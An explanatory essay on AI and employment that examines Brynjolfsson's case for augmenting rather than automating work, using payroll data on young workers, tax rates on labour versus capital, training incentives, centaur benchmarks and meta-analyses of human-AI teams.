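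The revised paper calls this second kind of use "complementary". Earlier versions used Anthropic's term, but in growth theory "labour-augmenting" describes technology that multiplies the effective amount of labour in a production function. "Complementary" describes more directly the relationship the researchers wanted to study.

This is the closest the Lab has come to testing the essay's main claim, and the results support its warning about substitution more than its hopes for augmentation. The Claude data cover help with existing tasks, but Brynjolfsson argues that the greatest benefit comes from entirely new kinds of work. He noted that 60% of people now have occupations that did not exist in 1940. The researchers acknowledge that their measure only partially captures new kinds of work.

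The payroll data also complicate the Turing Transformation, which implies that AI should open more jobs to beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, which comes from textbooks, than tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while experienced workers did better in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The entry-level pattern is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. If their explanation is right, AI has so far automated what beginners can offer and left experts' skills scarce. That would fit the Toronto economists' principle that it matters whose task a machine takes over, but not their optimism about who would benefit.

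### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these findings as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. In their preferred sample, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces that to 9 points. It is hard to say which figure is better, because some other shock may have hit graduates, or education may be the reason AI can do the work.

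Some of the decline also began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Exposed occupations gained ground at the start of the pandemic, and about 13 of the roughly 30 points they have lost since their 2020 peak only reversed that gain. Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, also found that the decline started before ChatGPT's release. But the pandemic gain was already gone when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years afterwards.

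National surveys show a smaller gap. From 2022 to 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration. Applying the 19% figure to the whole country would be unwise, but the decline in office work does not seem limited to ADP's clients.

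The Lab now tracks these trends through its public AI Economic Indicators. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen said in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that a "Canaries Dashboard" would update the paper's main results every month.

Independent research partly supports the findings. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used government records that match workers to employers. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Up to a quarter of the relative decline may have come from changes in monetary policy. Hiring also dropped as soon as ChatGPT appeared, too early for most firms to have reorganised their work around it, which suggests that AI was not the only cause.

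Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined a national survey for June, July and August 2026. They found that unemployment among recent graduates had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed.

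These findings are compatible. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a less exposed job is not unemployed, and in the ADP data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the jobs that young people lost in more exposed ones. Such graduates may still be worse off. If practical experience protects older workers from AI, people who never get a first job in a more exposed occupation will be unable to gain that experience there.

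## Why incentives favour automation, and the proposed remedies

A company that uses AI instead of hiring a graduate saves a salary, but the graduate loses a chance to start her career, and other firms may face a shortage of experienced workers ten years later. Brynjolfsson expects companies to automate more than is good for society, mainly because they do not bear the losses that automation causes other people.

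Economists usually defend markets with the first welfare theorem. Under certain conditions, market prices lead to an outcome in which nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. Brynjolfsson argues that AI breaks two of these conditions. The theorem takes technology as given, so it does not cover inventions that change what an economy can produce. It also assumes no externalities, which are costs or benefits to people outside a transaction, but when workers lose their jobs, their communities suffer too. For example, a firm that can save $5,000 a year by replacing a worker will do so even if this costs the rest of her town $8,000.

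This shows that markets can lead to bad choices, but not that they will lead to too much automation. Imitators capture some of the benefits of any invention, so markets may produce too little of both automating and augmenting AI. The harm from job loss is a reason to expect too much automation in particular, but augmentation can also eliminate jobs, as the bulldozer did.

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) offer a firmer reason. Bargaining, or a firm's wish to motivate its staff, can keep pay above the lowest wage workers would accept. An employer who automates such a job saves the whole wage, but society gains only the worker's time, which is worth less than the wage.

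### Why automation is tempting

Brynjolfsson thinks that technologists, businesspeople and policy-makers each have their own reasons to favour automation. Philosophers spent decades listing things that computers would never do, such as master chess or translate languages, and computer scientists took the lists as challenges. Replicating a human ability is also a more convenient project for a graduate student than attempting something nobody has ever done, because people have already shown that the ability is possible and useful.

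Executives can replace a person with a machine at one task, measure the difference and leave the rest of the business unchanged. Labour is the largest item in almost every company's budget, and cutting costs is often easier than finding new customers. Many investors also prefer "scalable" businesses, which often means businesses that can grow without hiring. Policy-makers have also written tax laws that favour machines over wages.

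Apart from the tax laws, these reasons mostly explain why automation is easy, not why it is excessive. If a clear goal makes research cheaper, or a simple swap lets a company avoid a painful reorganisation, those are real savings. Brynjolfsson also told Korinek that augmentation had been very profitable for the companies that did it well, which makes it less obvious why other companies need encouragement. The case for encouraging them requires either that executives are overlooking those profits or that society gains more from augmentation than the companies do. Brynjolfsson gives less evidence for either claim than he does for the convenience of automation.

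### Does augmentation create more value?

Brynjolfsson's claim that augmentation is worth more than automation rests largely on his examples of ancient Greeks with free clay pots and a bookshop with robot cashiers. He also argues that people and machines together can do far more tasks than people alone, so the work machines could take over from people is a small part of what is possible.

But both examples change two things at once. They compare machines doing old work alone with people using machines to create something new, and those differences can come apart:

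| | Existing product | New product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine works alone | Robot cashier in a bookshop | Search engine ranking billions of web pages |
| Person works with the machine | Driver moving earth with a bulldozer | Pilot flying passengers by jet |

The thought experiments show that new products can be worth much more than cheaper versions of old ones, but not that making new products requires people. Brynjolfsson lists scanning billions of web pages as something machines do well and humans cannot do. A company could follow his advice to invent something new and still employ almost nobody, and the wealth it created would then not increase workers' bargaining power.

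### Taxes

Brynjolfsson imagines two firms that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. Both owe corporate tax, but the government also collects payroll and income taxes on the first firm's wages, so it gets much less from the second.

The first firm pays a thousand salaries on top of earning its profit, so even a government that taxed all income at the same rate would collect more from it. The example is therefore weaker evidence of a tax bias than it looks, and any bias must come from differences in the rates. Congress made the top rates on wages and capital income equal in 1986, but by 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. Investors can also put off the tax until they sell, and their heirs never owe it on gains made before they inherited.

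Even these rates exaggerate the gap, because companies pay 21% on their profits first. A further 20% of the remaining 79% brings the total to 36.8%, almost the same as the top rate on wages. Capital's advantage comes largely from deductions, so effective rates matter more than statutory rates.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that the effective tax rate on labour was between 25.5% and 33.5%. They put the rate on software and equipment at about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. This gap could cause too much automation. Suppose a worker would do a job for $70 and a machine would cost $90. With a 30% tax on wages, the firm has to pay $100 for the worker to take home $70. If there is no tax on the machine, the firm will buy it, even though it uses $20 more of society's resources.

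The classic argument for taxing capital less comes from the economists Kenneth Judd and Christophe Chamley, who concluded in the mid-1980s that the best long-run tax on capital was zero. A yearly tax on the return to savings compounds, so it takes a larger share of money the longer people save it. People then invest less, and workers have fewer machines and lower wages. Brynjolfsson acknowledges in a footnote that his proposal reverses this result.

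Acemoglu and colleagues reply that such models usually let the government build up assets without limit. They instead require the government to balance its budget, and they judge from the evidence that capital responds to taxes about as much as labour does. Because flaws in the labour market already keep employment too low, they conclude that labour should be taxed at a lower rate than capital, about 18% compared with 27%.

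In their model, moving to those rates would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4%, but the gain in welfare would be worth only 0.38% of consumption. Taxes like these change decisions only where a machine and a worker cost nearly the same, so they would hardly protect anyone whose work AI can do for a tenth of the wage. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objects that the argument also leaves out the useful work people can do once a machine has freed them, as when a shop's cashiers are replaced by self-checkout machines.

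Brynjolfsson wanted the tax system to treat wages at least as well as capital income. He also saw a case for favouring wages, for example with a larger earned income tax credit, which tops up the pay of low earners. With such broad incentives, officials would not have to judge each invention, much as a carbon tax encourages many kinds of clean energy without a list of approved ones.

Congress has since cut taxes on machines further. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment and software at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) gives the effect on the tax that a company can expect to pay on the return from a new investment. For corporate equipment the rate fell from 10.8% to 3.3%, and for prepackaged software from 20.2% to 1.8%. For research and development it went from −28.5% to −47.2%, which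 is a large subsidy whether the research leads to automation or augmentation. (Acemoglu and colleagues measured effective rates differently, so the two sets of figures do not form a single series.)

The act also made the 2017 cuts in income tax permanent, so it lowered future taxes on both capital and labour, as Brookings (2026) noted. But workers already had those cuts in 2025, while the new deductions for machines went further than the old ones. Compared with the law just before the act, the gap is therefore wider. The effect on investment is probably small: the Congressional Research Service expects an increase of about 1.4%. Large corporations may also gain less than the new rates suggest because of other tax rules, according to Brookings' *Do existing tax rules weaken OBBBA’s pro-investment incentives?*

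In his conversation with Korinek, Brynjolfsson was also interested in a value-added tax (VAT), which he thought would treat labour and capital much more evenly. The United States has no national VAT. In countries that do, businesses pay it on their sales minus their purchases from other firms. The usual design suits his purpose poorly, because a firm can deduct the full price of a machine when it buys it but cannot deduct wages. An ordinary return on the machine therefore escapes the tax, as it largely does under the 2025 act. A VAT would still tax unusually high profits, which may matter more if a few AI companies earn most of them.

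### Training

Brynjolfsson cites research suggesting that companies may need to spend nine dollars on skills and other intangible human capital for every dollar they spend on machine learning. But companies have an incentive to spend too little on training, because workers may leave once they are trained. Suppose a $10,000 course would raise a worker's output by $15,000 at any company. If there is an even chance that she will leave as soon as she finishes, her employer can expect to gain at most $7,500 and will not pay for the course. She could pay for it herself, or accept lower wages while she learns, but many workers have no savings and cannot borrow. Brynjolfsson therefore wants governments to provide training directly or to subsidise companies that do.

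The argument for public support is strong, but someone still has to decide what to teach. If AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than experience, as the Lab's payroll study suggests, more classroom courses could prepare people for work that is disappearing. Subsidies for employers who give beginners practical experience would probably be better.

The 2025 act did little to lower taxes on training. Companies could already deduct its cost immediately, and the Congressional Research Service puts the corporate tax rate on investment in firm-specific skills at 1.8%, down from 1.9%. The rate on prepackaged software used to be much higher but is now the same, so training has lost a tax advantage over software.

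### Benchmarks for people working with AI

Brynjolfsson told Korinek in 2022 that AI researchers were remarkably good at hitting targets, but that too many targets involved imitating people. He planned to gather a group to devise measures of augmentation and hoped to publish them within about a year.

Andreas Haupt, a fellow at Brynjolfsson's lab, and Brynjolfsson called for "centaur evaluations" in *Position*, a 2025 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. In these evaluations, a person and an AI system work on a task together. Each evaluation must specify who takes part, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result.

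*AI should not be an imitation game*, a project guide from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, expresses a human-AI team's performance with model i as Y = fᵢ(K, L), where K is the amount of computing the model may use and L is the minutes of human time. It recommends reporting three baselines: the person alone, f(0, L); the AI alone, f(K, 0); and the two together, f(K, L). Uplift is how much either gains from the other.

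In this invented example, a lawyer has half an hour to find 100 errors in a set of contracts, working either alone or with one of two AI models.

| Errors found | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyer alone, f(0, L) | 50 | 50 |
| AI alone, f(K, 0) | 70 | 60 |
| Together, f(K, L) | 72 | 80 |
| Uplift for the lawyer | 22 | 30 |
| Uplift for the AI | 2 | 20 |

Model A would rank first on an ordinary benchmark, but Model B would rank first in a centaur evaluation. The last row matters most for the lawyer's pay. A law firm that already has Model A would find only two more errors with half an hour of her work, so it has little reason to hire her.

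Even Model B does not complement the lawyer in the economist's sense, because in half an hour she finds 50 errors without AI but adds only 20 to what the model finds. The AI would raise her contribution only if the team scored more than the sum of their separate scores. That sum is 110, and the test has only 100 errors. A centaur leaderboard could therefore rank highly some very helpful assistants that still weaken workers' bargaining position, unless its designers chose tasks with plenty of room for improvement.

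As of November 2026, four years after Brynjolfsson's promise, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab was still preparing its own centaur evaluations. The lab acknowledges that studies with people are slow, expensive and harder to reproduce. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, a parallel position paper at ICML, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose, as a compromise, keeping cheap tests of AI alone for screening, using simulated people during development and saving real participants for systems close to release.

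Other researchers have already built tests along these lines. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *CentaurEval*, gave programming tasks to 45 experienced developers and five language models. The models alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, the developers alone 18.89%, and the developers with AI 31.11%. The developers did add more with AI than without it. But Luo and colleagues kept only the kinds of task that leading models almost always failed, and added tedious work to slow people down. Their results show that such tasks exist, but not how common they are or how long newer models will keep failing them.

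In *CentaurBench*, Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues (2026) found that on five of seven work tasks, the model that did the task best was not the best at helping with it. Only one model's advice was better on average than no advice. This supports the complaint that ordinary benchmarks miss how well a model helps, though the advice went to a weaker language model standing in for the worker, and people might use it differently.

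### Do people and AI work better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, people sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

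Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Teams of people and AI again did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not include a test of the AI alone.

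These averages partly reflect how researchers set up the experiments. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. The newer analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the division of work may not have caused the improvement. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the earlier studies, found tentative signs that teams do better when people learn whether their answers were right.

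The evidence gives engineers good reason to design better ways for people and AI to work together, which is what Haupt and Brynjolfsson want benchmarks to encourage. It is less reassuring about jobs, because AI will outperform people at more tasks as it improves, and adding a person to the AI has tended to make results worse on such tasks. A benchmark that reports the AI's score beside the team's would also help managers see when to remove the person.

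### Pro-worker AI

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, all at MIT, agree with much of Brynjolfsson's diagnosis but want governments to direct technology more actively. In a 2023 policy memo on "pro-worker AI", they also called for equal taxes on labour and machines. They wanted more federal money for research on technology that complements workers, limits on workplace surveillance, and a centre of AI expertise within the government. The centre could advise on whether tools sold as helping teachers or health workers are suitable for public programmes.

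In earlier work, Acemoglu and colleagues explained why they would go beyond taxes. If inventors who work on automation have less time for inventions that help workers, society may need to redirect their efforts even when tax rates are ideal. Where ideal rates can't be achieved, they also support a separate tax on automation. In their model, a tax of about 10% would discourage firms from replacing workers for small savings, without making machines more expensive in tasks that machines already do best.

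To tax machines that replace workers, officials would have to decide which machines do so, a kind of judgement that Brynjolfsson's broad incentives avoid. Public purchasing is more promising, because a school system or hospital can try a tool with its own staff and see how it affects their work before buying it.
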